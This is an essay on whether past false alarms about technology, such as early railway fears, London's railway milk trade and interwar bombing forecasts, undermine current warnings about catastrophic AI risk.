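# Past predictions of technological catastrophe and what they show about forecasting transformative AI

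## The argument from past false alarms

People have warned for centuries that new technologies would ruin the societies that adopted them. They warned about the printing press, the railway, the bomber and the computer, and much of what they feared never happened. Some writers now make the argument from past false alarms, which is that warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are probably wrong because earlier warnings about technology were wrong.

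In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller used past false alarms to answer the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports a similar estimate, of more than 10 percent, from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Mueller said little about how AI might do this and instead listed earlier prophecies. After the First World War, a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second, H. G. Wells announced that the end of "everything we call life" was near. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. European civilisation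 survived its next war, which killed tens of millions of people, and the nuclear war Morgenthau predicted has not happened.

Mueller also objected that the AI warning is stated as a probability. Morgenthau lost credibility as the years passed because he had been certain. A forecaster who puts the risk at 10 percent can claim to have been 90 percent right if humanity is still here in ten years.

### The premises and the conclusion

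Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. People have greeted one important new technology after another with warnings of disaster.
2. The disasters did not arrive.
3. Where a technology did cause trouble, people adapted, often in ways that nobody had foreseen.
4. AI is another important new technology, and the warnings about it resemble the earlier ones.
5. So the warnings about AI are probably wrong.

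The word "probably" is needed because the argument is an induction from a track record. It doesn't consider how AI works or what AI might do, so someone could accept every premise without knowing anything about computers, which is part of its appeal.

A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new case, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that set. An insurer pricing cover for a nineteen-year-old driver starts with other nineteen-year-old drivers (the reference class) and the share of them who crashed (the base rate), then considers the particular driver. In the argument from past false alarms, the reference class is technologies that people feared, and the outcome is disaster. Dossier's online article *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine such technologies: writing, the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph,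 the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games, and the internet with social media. By Dossier's account, none of them ended in ruin, so the base rate is zero in nine. The article grants that AI could be different, then treats the question as a bet with odds based on history. Other people would choose other cases, and much of the disagreement over the argument is about which cases belong in the class.

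The warnings mostly concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a magazine feature, the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) treats that revolution, which began in Britain in the late 18th century, as the first wave of technology to transform the economic system. An AI system of any design qualifies as transformative if it changes the economy and daily life enough, whether for better or worse.

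### The argument at its strongest

A list of silly predictions is easy to compile and dismiss, so the argument is stronger when its defenders can explain why people keep making such predictions.

One explanation is that people become alarmed by a technology because it is new. The sociologist Stanley Cohen coined the term "moral panic" for a period of intense public fear about a perceived threat to a society's values. The media amplify the fear, and it ends in calls for control. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, the recurring alarm over each new medium fits Cohen's description, and those who want restrictions predictably present unfamiliar things as inherently dangerous.

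If that is right, an alarm carries little information. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 100 new technologies are truly dangerous. If people raise the alarm about all 100, then 5 percent of the technologies they fear are dangerous, the same share as among new technologies in general. If they raise it about the 5 dangerous technologies and only 19 of the 95 safe ones, then 5 of the 24 feared technologies are dangerous, or about 21 percent, and an alarm is well worth heeding. The first premise, in its strongest version, is that people sound the alarm almost regardless of the danger. An alarm then leaves the estimated risk near the base rate, which is close to zero according to the second premise.

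The other explanation is that a forecaster can see the trade, custom or institution that a machine threatens much more easily than how people will adapt, because much of that response does not exist yet. Even a careful forecaster would then lean towards gloom. Dossier makes the point about jobs, whose destruction is vivid and immediate while their creation is diffuse and slow. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), which compares AI with several earlier technologies, makes a broader version of the point. It argues that past transitions, from writing to the internet, were disruptive but became governable as new norms, standards and institutions emerged. It also likens AI to nuclear technology, with its risk of irreversible catastrophe, so it gives the argument at most partial support. Mueller's example is the Cold War, which ended with almost no fighting after decades in which the two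 sides had built thousands of supposedly civilisation-ending weapons.

### Who argues this way

The most careful version of this argument comes from the economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015). *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* compares what economists wrote about machinery from the Industrial Revolution onwards with what followed. They found that the predictions of widespread technological unemployment were by and large wrong, though they insist that the people whom machines displaced suffered real harm. In a passage that the blog joakimbook (2017) reproduces, they observe that David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, was "so terribly wrong" about machinery and the demand for labour, and that modern economists should therefore be cautious about predicting the end of work.

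A year later, the three published a short summary on the LSE business blog, titled *Historical predictions that technology would bring calamity have largely failed* (Vickers, Mokyr and Ziebarth, 2016). The title is a stronger claim than the text supports. They doubt the "more extreme" fears about permanent unemployment and a loss of meaning, but they expect the transition to be painful for some workers and industries, and they suggest that governments could soften it by redistributing income.

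James A. Lewis, who directed the technology programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, left far less room for exceptions. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he called the fear of AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". His cases include a 1964 announcement in the *New Republic* that the world had entered an age of famine, claims from the early 1970s that the planet could not sustain 4 billion people, and peak oil. He also includes a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time, which he contrasts with a Covid-19 toll of 7 million over three years. This is a poor example because 7 million is the number of deaths that countries reported, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone.

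Lewis makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he regards as the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. He thinks the fear of nuclear war, though reasonable, became the template for imaginary catastrophes afterwards.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in June 2023 in a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*). He wrote on the website of his firm, a16z, that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, "has sparked a moral panic". He conceded that many technologies have had bad outcomes and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about, but he claimed that panic inflates a possibly legitimate concern until people can no longer think about it clearly.

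Andreessen supported his history by pointing to Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old fears of new things. Its podcast opened with a manifesto, which Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) quotes to attack it. The producers said that the telephone, the bicycle and the novel had turned out well and that the fears about them were foolish. They asked why people insist each time that this time is different, and "Why can't we trust our own history?" The project's founder, Louis Anslow, has since applied the same thinking to AI in Rational Optimist Society's *New Podcast*, where the precedents include coffee, chess and the Walkman.

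By the autumn of 2026, with talk of extinction in the news, the argument had become common in opinion columns. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) called history "a helpful guide" to AI. *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All* (2026), published on the conservative site PJ Media, covered overpopulation, the ozone hole, the year 2000 computer bug and the supposed effects of train travel on the human body in a few paragraphs.

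*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of reasons for doubting that AI is dangerous, classifies the argument from past false alarms as a mistake, and the writer Scott Alexander objects that a handful of failed predictions cannot show that predictions fail in general. Part of the problem is the fourth premise, that the new warnings resemble the old ones. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) treats talk of AI catastrophe as a moral panic but describes two ways it departs from Cohen's pattern. The leading voices on catastrophic AI risk are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies building AI, rather than the outside moralists who start Cohen's panics. The fear is also directed at an imagined, hyper-capable version of a commercial product rather than at a marginal group of people.

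### How large a harm people feared

"Disaster" covers a great deal in these lists, and it helps to sort the fears by size.

Local harm falls on particular people, trades or customs while the rest of society carries on. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* recounts how Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe near Venice, petitioned the Doge against printers in the early 1470s, complaining that their cheap books were teaching young girls sinfulness from Ovid. Most of Dossier's nine cases concern similarly local harms. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates feared that writing would weaken people's memories. Critics of the telegraph worried about leisure, and critics of the Kodak camera worried about privacy.

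Social breakdown is a larger catastrophe, in which the economy, public order or the food supply fails across a whole society, though survivors could eventually rebuild. This category includes permanent mass unemployment, the famines that Lewis mentions, and the expected failure of everything electronic on 1 January 2000. It also includes most of what people in the 1920s feared from the next war, since they talked about the end of European civilisation and seldom about the end of the species.

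An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. After extinction, nobody is left to adapt, and after an unrecoverable collapse, survivors may adapt but not enough to restore civilisation.

Most of the historical fears belong to the two smaller sizes. Mokyr and colleagues name three prominent anxieties about technology since the 18th century, and none is about extinction. People feared that machines would take their work, that machines would make work or life less human, and that technical progress would run out. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), a Palladium essay on the history of apocalyptic beliefs, dates the popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation to after the First World War. According to the essay, the Industrial Revolution produced no such fear. Some Victorian intellectuals worried that industrial civilisation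 would end when coal ran out, but the idea made almost no impression on the public. The starting date is rough because the essay relies on wide reading rather than a count of texts. Still, it fits Lewis's view that the bomb set the pattern for later fears. If the date is about right, the popular record of very large warnings goes back about a century, and its early decades were mainly about weapons.

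A few cases are hard to classify. *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (Kitson, 2026) reports that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that they might reduce humanity to "degenerate serfs". Whether this counts as social breakdown or something permanent depends on whether people could later regain their freedom, which the newspapers presumably did not discuss.

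Current warnings about AI cover all three scales of harm. Andreessen lists fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society and take all the jobs, and he answers them in different ways. On jobs, he relies on history, noting that the panics over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s ended with more jobs at higher wages than ever before. On extinction, he compares the worried to apocalyptic cults, but his main argument is that AI is mathematics and code and will no more come alive than a toaster will. That argument does not depend on whether past fears about technology were false alarms.

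### How a prediction of disaster fails

The second premise, that the disasters did not arrive, also runs several things together. A warning can fail in at least five ways.

- The mechanism was false. In the 1890s people warned that cycling would give riders a disfiguring "bicycle face", and there was no such condition.
- The mechanism was real but its size was wrong. Between the wars some people correctly foresaw the bombing of cities and, in Palladium's judgement, greatly overestimated its strategic effects.
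- People averted the harm. Scientists warned that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed to phase those chemicals out.
- The harm has not come yet. Morgenthau's nuclear war has not happened, and the weapons that would fight it still exist.
- The harm came and society absorbed it. Factories rapidly wiped out Britain's handloom weavers after 1815, and the transition was largely over within a generation, according to Mokyr and colleagues.

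A false alarm, strictly speaking, is a warning of serious harm that did not follow and would not have followed even if nobody had acted. "Bicycle face" clearly fits this definition, but the ozone warning was a self-defeating prophecy, a warning that fails because people act on it. PJ Media lists the ozone hole alongside the train stories, and the two do look alike if we consider only the outcome. To tell them apart, we have to work out what would have happened if nobody had acted, which we cannot observe.

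A list of failed warnings also excludes the opposite error, in which people failed to predict a technology's serious harm or ignored those who did.

The same episode can also fall under more than one heading, depending on the prediction. People who said that machinery would put the whole working class out of work overestimated the scale of the harm, but a handloom weaver who said in 1815 that the factories would end his trade was right.

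## Railway fears and what railways did to the milk trade

Lists of false alarms, such as PJ Media's, often include railways. According to the usual stories, people in the 1820s expected locomotives to stop cows grazing and hens laying, and learned men thought that passengers would suffocate or go mad. People certainly held some fears of this kind, but other stories come from a single book written decades later, and a few have no known source.

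### The cows and the hens

Samuel Smiles, the Victorian author of *Self-Help* and popular biographies of engineers, made the cow story famous. His hero was George Stephenson, a self-taught colliery mechanic who became the engineer of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. The line opened in 1830 after a long fight with landowners and canal companies. Smiles published the first edition of his biography of Stephenson in 1857, more than thirty years after that fight reached Parliament.

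Smiles writes in *Lives of George and Robert Stephenson*, a later version of the book, that in 1825 the canal companies published pamphlets and hired newspapers to revile the railway. According to these attacks, cows would stop grazing and hens would stop laying. Poisoned air from the engines would kill birds in flight, and sparks would burn down the houses beside the line. Horses would die out, nobody would buy oats or hay, and country inns would go out of business. The attacks also included the claim that a locomotive was too heavy to move.

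Smiles names no pamphlet, newspaper or author for any of these claims, although he gives references for other quotations in the same chapter. The last claim contradicts most of the others. He seems to have combined objections from different people for comic effect.

The earliest trace of the cow story is a barrister's denial that locomotives had stopped cows giving milk. A committee of the House of Commons began to examine the railway bill on 21 March 1825, and a barrister named Adam opened the case for the railway. As Smiles quotes him, Adam pointed to collieries where locomotives already hauled coal and said that none of the "tremendous consequences" had followed. The horses had not started, "nor the cows ceased to give their milk", nor had ladies miscarried at the sight of an engine doing four and a half miles an hour. Someone may have made the claim about cows by then, or Adam may have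 exaggerated his opponents' claims to mock them. Most readers know the speech through Smiles, but the minutes could settle the wording. The Science Museum Group's catalogue lists the *Proceedings of the Committee of the House of Commons* as a 772-page volume from 1825.

The fear that engines would frighten animals is better documented for horses. Opponents claimed that locomotives would terrify horses so badly that riding or ploughing near the line would be dangerous, and Stephenson had to answer this claim when he testified. He said that horses learned to take no notice. Around Killingworth, the colliery near Newcastle where his engines had worked for eleven years, cattle kept grazing as the engines passed and the farmers made no complaints. Anyone who doubted him could have visited Killingworth, as several parties of Liverpool businessmen did to see the engines.

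Parliament rejected the bill in 1825 and passed a revised one the next year. In Smiles's account of the 1826 debate, Sir Isaac Coffin asks whether the House is aware of the smoke, the hiss and the whirl, and says that no cattle could see the engines "without dismay". In Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates, Coffin's speech does not mention cattle. He objects to a railway that would invade widows' premises, and asks how anyone would like one under his parlour window. Hansard did not yet print speeches word for word, so the missing lines don't prove that anyone made them up.

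Smiles is less fair to Edward Stanley, a future prime minister. He wrote that Stanley "undertook to prove" that the trains would take ten hours and that only horses could pull them. The first passenger trains covered the 31 miles in about two hours. But according to Hansard, Stanley was describing the promoters' own plans. He said they had first promised twelve miles an hour and now proposed three, with horses doing nearly all the work, so the trip would be barely faster than the canal's twelve hours. He had some grounds for this, because the promoters' second prospectus had offered to do without locomotives if Parliament preferred. Stanley also argued that Parliament should proceed very cautiously because it could not undo the harm if the experiment failed.

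A third quotation changed within Smiles's own work. In 1825 a reviewer in the *Quarterly Review* ridiculed a plan to run trains to Woolwich at twice the speed of a stagecoach, and would as soon have expected the people of Woolwich to let themselves be fired off on a rocket. The same article supported the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, as Smiles acknowledges when he quotes it at length. But in the preface to the 1868 edition of *The Life of George Stephenson and of his Son Robert Stephenson*, Smiles has "a writer of eminence" declare that he himself would as soon ride a rocket as travel by rail at such a speed. Charles Reade, a Victorian novelist, went further and turned a supporter of railways who doubted one promise about speed into an enemy of railways. His satire, which The Victorian Web reproduces, gives the *Quarterly*'s joke about betting on the Thames against the Woolwich railway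 to a "Heavy Review" whose motto was to stand by the turnpikes.

Neither Smiles's account nor the 1826 debate contains a prediction that railways would ruin the dairy market. Smiles's pamphleteers worried about the markets for oats, hay, horses and rooms at country inns. A modern reader can easily infer that dairy farmers would go bankrupt too, because cows that don't graze give less milk. The closest thing to a dairy farmer's complaint is in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, a novel of the early 1870s, where a landholder named Mrs Waule predicts "in a tone of deep melancholy" that the cows will all cast their calves (miscarry) if the railway crosses a field called the Near Close. Eliot had grown up in the countryside in the years she was writing about, so she may have heard people talk like this, but the novel is fiction written some forty years later.

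### Mad passengers, breathless passengers and horse manure

The historian Stephan Deutinger went through the archives of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and, in *Über „fortschaffende Mechanik“ und „eiserne Kunststraßen“* (2012), calls the most popular medical story about early railways a legend that persists in history books. In the story, a board of Bavarian doctors warned before Germany's first steam railway opened in 1835 that the speed would gravely injure passengers and even onlookers. In many versions the injury is madness.

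The academy's archives do hold real expert opinions on railways, but they address other questions. In 1815 the engineer Joseph von Baader applied for a patent on an improved railway, and three physicists and mathematicians examined it. One accepted that the invention was new and would work, but suspected that railways would suit only a few districts. Another found the design awkward in places but recommended supporting it because he thought the idea was sure to matter for trade. The third, Julius Konrad von Yelin, listed its mechanical faults and added, without being directly asked about cost, that it would be too expensive.

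Baader got his patent, and in 1825 the state gave him 8,000 gulden for a full-size test track about 250 metres long in the park of Nymphenburg Palace. Three commissions inspected it. The academy's members applauded the demonstration but declined to say whether the system would work on a large scale. The government's specialists concluded that railways could pay only in special cases. Their judgement had the most influence, and the new king preferred canals anyway. The experts who actually advised Bavaria therefore expected too little of railways. Baader was wrong too, since he wanted to replace steam engines with horses. He died two weeks before two locomotives imported from England began running between Nuremberg and Fürth.

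Dionysius Lardner, an Irish writer who explained science and engineering to the public, supposedly said that high-speed rail travel was impossible because passengers would die of asphyxia. Lists of bad predictions rarely cite a book or lecture for the remark, and nobody seems to have found it in his writings. Lardner did attack the plans for Box Tunnel on the Great Western Railway. He calculated that a train whose brakes failed on the slope would leave the tunnel at 120 miles an hour, and the railway's engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, replied that Lardner had left out friction and air resistance. That forecast was also bad, but another engineer could check the calculation behind it. The asphyxia story may have come from confusing Lardner's runaway train with the common fear that smoke would choke people in tunnels, though this is a guess.

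In the last of these stories, *The Times* predicted in 1894 that every street in London would be under nine feet of horse manure within fifty years. The historian Stephen Davies spread the story widely in a 2004 essay, and people who argue from past false alarms like to cite it because the motor car removed the problem. *The Times* searched its own pages for the article and could not find it. London did have a lot of manure in the 1890s. Railways had been running for more than sixty years by then, and they had filled the streets with horses carrying people and goods to and from the stations, so if anyone did warn in 1825 that railways would make the horse extinct, they were very wrong.

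### How an embellished story biases the argument

Silly stories are the best evidence that people raise the alarm over new technology almost regardless of the danger. A doctor who thinks that watching a train causes madness is alarmed only because trains are new. An official who thinks that a railway will lose money has reasons, even if they turn out to be bad, so his mistake is weak evidence about whether people panic over novelty. When the legend of the doctor replaces the story of the official, the past looks more hysterical than it was.

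The legends also obscure how many well-placed people underestimated the railway in the 1820s. Harrison, one of the barristers against the 1825 bill, told the committee he would show that a locomotive could not manage six miles an hour. Fyfe's *On the Opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, 1830* describes trials four years later in which Stephenson's engine Rocket pulled loads at up to 25 miles an hour and ran unloaded at 35. Francis Giles, an engineer of twenty-two years' experience, testified that no engineer in his senses would take a railway through Chat Moss, a deep bog on the route, but the line did go through it. Sir John Barrow of the Admiralty, who supported the railway, expected a few hundred passengers a year and advised the promoters not even to hint at carrying them.

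The promoters did little better at predicting passenger traffic. Their first prospectus dealt with passengers in one vague paragraph, and they were surprised when more people turned up than the first trains could hold. By 1866, according to Smiles, the railways of Great Britain carried about 314 million passengers a year. Stagecoaches had carried about 30 million in 1834. Supporters and opponents alike mostly underestimated the speed and traffic of railways, although the stories about cows and madness, taken alone, suggest that people in the 1820s exaggerated what railways would do.

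Copying adds another distortion. A reader who finds the cow story in a newspaper column, a podcast and a book may count three pieces of evidence, though all three writers could have taken it from Smiles or from someone who had read him. Smiles had a reason to make the doubters look foolish, because it made Stephenson look more heroic. Later writers choose these stories because they are funny, so a collection of them is a biased sample that leaves out dull, half-right forecasts and gives a distorted base rate. Coffin, for instance, asked what would become of coachmen and innkeepers, which was a fair question because railways destroyed most of the long-distance coaching trade within about twenty years.

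The early railway did have some false alarms. Removing the unreliable stories leaves fewer examples, but some of those do support the argument.

### Fears with better evidence, and people who died

The fear of tunnels is the clearest example. According to Railway Wonders of the World's *When Railways Were New*, a popular history that gives no references, English doctors were less alarmed by trains than French doctors were, except when it came to tunnels. One physician thought tunnels would expose healthy people to colds and consumption. Another said the noise, sudden darkness and echoes would together give passengers "a thrill of annihilation". Opponents of the Great Western Railway used the same fear against Box Tunnel in Parliament, where Stephenson and Brunel had to argue that engine fumes would not smother anyone.

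In 1837 two medical men, two surveyors and a lecturer in chemistry went into Primrose Hill Tunnel in London to test whether the air would harm passengers. They saw steam near the roof, but the air stayed clear for many feet above their heads. They concluded that a well-constructed tunnel was no more dangerous than open track or a turnpike road, and that fears for passengers' health were "perfectly futile and groundless". This fits the definition of a false alarm fairly well, although the conclusion covered only well-constructed tunnels. If builders made tunnels taller and airier because people were afraid of suffocating, the fear contributed a little to their safety. Inspection was a sensible way to deal with this kind of fear, because it could be done in a day and, if the inspectors had been wrong, the harm would have fallen on a few passengers and the railway could have been closed.

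Some of the objections were about privilege. When surveyors planned to take the London and Birmingham Railway through the estate of Sir Astley Cooper, a former surgeon to George IV, he told them that if this sort of thing went on they would "destroy the nobility" in a very few years. Cooper was one of the country's most eminent medical men, but in this exchange he complained about his land and did not mention harm to anyone's lungs. The headmaster of Eton feared that a railway would undermine his boys' discipline and cause floods. The parliamentary record has the same emphasis. Hansard reports that in March 1825 members argued over whether the canal already provided enough transport. In 1826 they argued about property, freight charges and the canals' monopoly.

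Harrington finds in *The Neuroses of the Railway* that people who objected on medical, social or environmental grounds all saw the railway as unnatural and at odds with the countryside, traditional communities and the human body. This supports the argument from past false alarms better than the example of the Bavarian doctors does, because if the unease came first and people found reasons for it afterwards, their particular reasons would be weak evidence of danger.

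But railways did kill people, and some of the fears were about things that had already happened. The pamphleteers Smiles describes said that boilers would burst and blow passengers to atoms. Stephenson himself told the committee in 1825 that a locomotive driver at Middleton Colliery, near Leeds, had been drinking and weighed down the safety valve, and that he was killed when the engine blew up.

On 15 September 1830 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened with a procession of trains. William Huskisson, a member of Parliament for Liverpool, had spoken for the railway in the 1826 debate because he wanted to break the canals' monopoly. When his train stopped for water, he got down onto the track and went to the door of the Duke of Wellington's carriage to speak to him. The Rocket came up on the other line and struck Huskisson, who died that evening. Crowds had gathered along the route to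 see the trains, and the organisers decided to go on to Manchester because they feared what would happen if they didn't.

Railway travel later became fairly safe for passengers. Smiles reports that in 1866, 15 passengers in Great Britain died in accidents from causes beyond their own control, or about one for every 20 million journeys. Lightning killed 19 people that year. Smiles chose the death count most favourable to the railways, since it excludes passengers who died through their own carelessness and the men who worked on the trains and the track. But the count is low enough to show that people who expected ordinary passengers to die in large numbers were wrong. Smiles credits constant inspection, signals, the electric telegraph and a system that locked the points to match the signals, most of which did not exist in 1830. A forecaster in 1830 who assumed that the railways of 1866 would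 run with the same precautions would reasonably have expected far more deaths.

### How railway milk took over London

People who tell the cow story leave out that railways did transform dairy farming. The geographer P. J. Atkins (1978) explains how in *The Growth of London's Railway Milk Trade, c. 1845-1914*. In the early 1850s, London got nearly all of its milk from within eight or nine miles of the Royal Exchange. Probably more than 20,000 cows lived there to supply it, many of them in sheds in the middle of the city. The cows had to be close because milk could turn sour within a few hours in hot weather, and carts were too slow to bring it from any distance.

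Trains were fast enough to carry milk to London, and the first railway milk arrived in 1845 from around Romford and Brentwood in Essex. Farmers there would have laughed at the idea a few years earlier. By 1853 the railways were bringing in 0.9 million gallons a year, only around a twentieth of what London drank, and the trade grew slowly for another decade.

Several ordinary problems held back the railway milk trade. The wagons had poor springs, and the shaking mixed the cream into the milk, which dealers disliked because they made part of their profit by skimming the cream off. Cans from branch lines stood for hours in the sun on open platforms, waiting for a connection. Essex had little cold groundwater for cooling the milk before it left. Customers who could afford to be choosy paid up to three farthings more a quart for milk from town cows, and railway milk kept its reputation as a poor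 man's drink until the mid-1870s.

The cost of rail transport kept distant farms out of the London milk market. In 1852 the Great Western Railway charged 1.75 old pence a gallon to bring milk from more than 40 miles away. Milk sold in London for 4 or 5 pence a quart, or 16 to 20 pence a gallon, so transport took up roughly a tenth of what the customer paid.

Cattle plague changed people's minds about railway milk. The disease, now called rinderpest, reached London's cowsheds in June 1865, and over the next eighteen months it affected at least half of the city's cows. *London's Intra-Urban Milk Supply, circa 1790-1914* (Atkins, 1977) reports that the members of one east London cowkeepers' association had 4,873 cows and by November had sold more than half of them at a loss. To keep supplying their customers, the keepers bought milk from the country. The Great Western saw how much the traffic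 might earn, and it cut its charges for long distances while raising them for short ones.

At the height of the epidemic, J. C. Clutterbuck, a writer on farming, predicted that the trade would later return to its original condition and that railway milk from distant dairies would disappear. Imports did fall in 1867, but they rose in 1868 and then in every year but one until 1914. Atkins thinks much of the epidemic's effect was psychological, because it forced dealers to accept that the country could supply the city, which had seemed inconceivable a few years earlier. Some cowkeepers gave up their cows and became wholesalers of country milk.

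Cooling then widened the area from which milk could come. Milk coolers came into use from 1872. They used well or spring water and could not make milk colder than the water. Farmers resisted the expense until large dairy companies required cooling in their contracts. Chemical preservatives followed in the mid-1870s, first borax and boracic acid and later formalin, a solution of formaldehyde. By 1900 about half of London's dairymen used them, and dealers could choose from about twenty brands. One expert estimated in 1899 that without preservatives a third of London's milk would spoil at the height of summer.

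The trains improved as well, though the railway companies complained throughout that milk did not pay. Before 1865 milk sometimes took more than ten hours to travel the 77 miles from Swindon to London, but in 1902 it took less than two. London drew its milk from about 10 miles around before 1840, from 20 to 25 miles in 1860, and from as far as 200 miles away by 1900. Railways were the largest single source of London's milk by 1870 and supplied more than all other sources combined before the end of the 1870s. By 1914 town cows and road carts supplied at most 4 percent.

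### Who lost

The cowkeepers of London lost their trade. Atkins pieced together these numbers for the county of London from inspectors' reports and agricultural returns:

| Year | Cows | Herds |
|---|---|---|
| 1864 | about 18,300 | 1,361 |
| 1867 | 9,753 | no count |
| 1874 | 14,702 | about 1,300 |
| 1890 | 9,104 | 628 |
| 1900 | 5,040 | 320 |
| 1914 | 2,697 | 164 |

The railway was only one cause of the decline in London's cow numbers. They peaked around 1860, before trains carried much milk to the city, and the table shows that they partly recovered after the plague. Two other cattle diseases, pleuropneumonia and foot-and-mouth, had been killing the city's cows since Parliament allowed the import of live foreign cattle in 1842. Builders took over the pastures. Health officers began to demand drains, ventilation and clean water, and after the City of London, the old district at the centre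 of the capital, brought in its rules in 1853, ten of its 26 cowsheds closed within about three years. Atkins does not think any one of these pressures was enough by itself. But without milk brought in by train, a city of several million people would have had strong reasons to keep its cows despite their expense and smell.

Farmhouse cheesemaking declined in Wiltshire, Derbyshire and Leicestershire wherever a farmer could reach a station twice a day. Cheap factory cheese from abroad also contributed, by bringing prices down sharply in 1878 and 1879. Many farmers escaped a failing business by selling milk, which brought in money quickly, while a cheesemaker might wait a year for the stock to mature. According to Atkins, the women who had made the cheese were happy to give it up. The farmers were then in a weak position against the wholesalers, who knew the London market and could hold on to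 a farmer's empty cans when they wanted no more of his milk. From the mid-1870s to the early 1890s supply mostly grew faster than demand, and the price farmers received fell.

Raw milk can carry tuberculosis, typhoid fever and scarlet fever, a danger unrelated to the railways' smoke and noise. Victorian country cowsheds were dirty, and town sheds were so foul that Atkins compares them to the stables Hercules had to clean. The railway trade added other risks. Dealers poured small lots from can to can on crowded station platforms, which let in more dirt and bacteria. Farmers who used preservatives could hold back one milking and send it with the next, so some milk was more than a day old when it reached London. The preservatives slowed souring, the one warning that customers could taste. It is hard to say whether country milk made more people ill than town milk had. After 1901, officials came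 to disapprove of preservatives, and dealers turned to heating the milk instead, which kills many of the bacteria.

Many people gained. As wages rose and the milk improved, Londoners drank much more of it. Middle-class customers of one large company, the Aylesbury Dairy, bought about 12 gallons a head in 1876 and about 24 in 1902.

Nobody arguing about railways in 1825 foresaw any of this. The people who worried about cows, if there were many of them, pictured an engine frightening an animal in a field beside the line. Adam and Stephenson answered that fear correctly, since cows do go on grazing beside a railway. The cows that disappeared were in sheds in Islington and Lambeth, and they went half a century later, because farmers in Wiltshire could cool their milk and get it to Paddington by breakfast. A clever forecaster in 1825 might have guessed that faster transport would let food come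 from further away. To predict what happened to London's cows, he would also have had to foresee a cattle epidemic, a fall in the price of cheese and a change in the Great Western's charge per gallon of milk.

The dairy trade knew far more about milk than Parliament did, but it wrongly dismissed the idea of bringing milk to London by rail. People ridiculed the Great Western in 1860 when it took its first regular consignment from Maidenhead, 24 miles from London. A trade paper recalled in 1878 that a proposal to send thousands of gallons a day from Derbyshire would once have seemed "the dream of a mind diseased". By that year, Derbyshire farmers were giving up cheese to send their milk to London.

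## Forecasts of destruction by bombing, checked against the war

In the 1920s and 1930s, British officials who feared bombing repeatedly put numbers on the harm they expected, which people who feared railways had rarely done. After the Second World War, historians could compare those numbers with what had happened.

Between the wars, many people in Britain expected the next war to open with a "knock-out blow". They thought an enemy would send a huge fleet of bombers to wreck London, perhaps without declaring war, and force the government to surrender within days or weeks. Brett Holman's *Spectre and spectacle* (2023) explains that people feared aircraft so much because the English Channel could no longer keep a war at a safe distance. German airships and aeroplanes had already bombed London, Hull and Edinburgh in the First World War. Those raids killed 1,413 people, according to the official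 count given in Jones's *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). That was far fewer than died in a bad week on the Western Front, but the dead included 18 children at a school in Poplar.

Soldiers and novelists spread forecasts of destruction by bombing. Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, argued in 1921 that bombers would decide future wars by attacking cities, and that these wars would be short enough to kill fewer people than trench warfare had. In *War over England* (1936), by the British air commodore L. E. O. Charlton, the country surrenders in two days after an attack that begins with only 18 aircraft. Airminded's *Facing Armageddon*, a talk by Holman, quotes a 1934 novel in which eight hundred German aircraft break through the defences and survivors die insane from the memory. H. G. Wells included a gas attack on a city much like London in the film *Things to Come*.

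The best-known statement came from Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister. On 10 November 1932 he told the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street, because "the bomber will always get through". The only defence, he said, was to kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy did. He also said the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and that bombing would be the biggest cause.

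Baldwin had some reason to doubt his own forecast. *‘Despised and Neglected’?*, Alexander's study of British fighter defence, reports that in the 1931 air exercises fighters intercepted 83 percent of daylight raids and 46 percent of night raids on London. Alexander calls Baldwin disingenuous and thinks he was trying to energise the disarmament talks in Geneva. Holman, by contrast, thinks the exercises of the early 1930s confirmed how hard it was to catch bombers before they reached their target. Both readings are possible, because intercepting a bomber in an exercise does not show that the fighter would have shot it down.

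### Tons, casualties and days

To forecast casualties (killed and injured), official planners multiplied the tons of bombs an enemy could drop in a day by the number of casualties expected per ton and by the number of days the attack would last. The social researcher Richard Titmuss traced the origins of these numbers in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), a volume of Britain's official history of the war.

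Its first chapter, *The Expected Attack*, shows how British estimates of the bomb tonnage an enemy could drop rose between 1922 and 1937. The Germans had dropped about three tons on London in their worst raid of the First World War. In 1922 Lord Balfour was chairing the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British defence planning. He thought a continental enemy could drop 75 tons a day indefinitely. The Air Staff, the air force's planners, estimated in 1924 that an enemy would drop 100 tons on the first day. They raised their estimate to 150 tons a day in 1934 and 644 tons a day in 1937.

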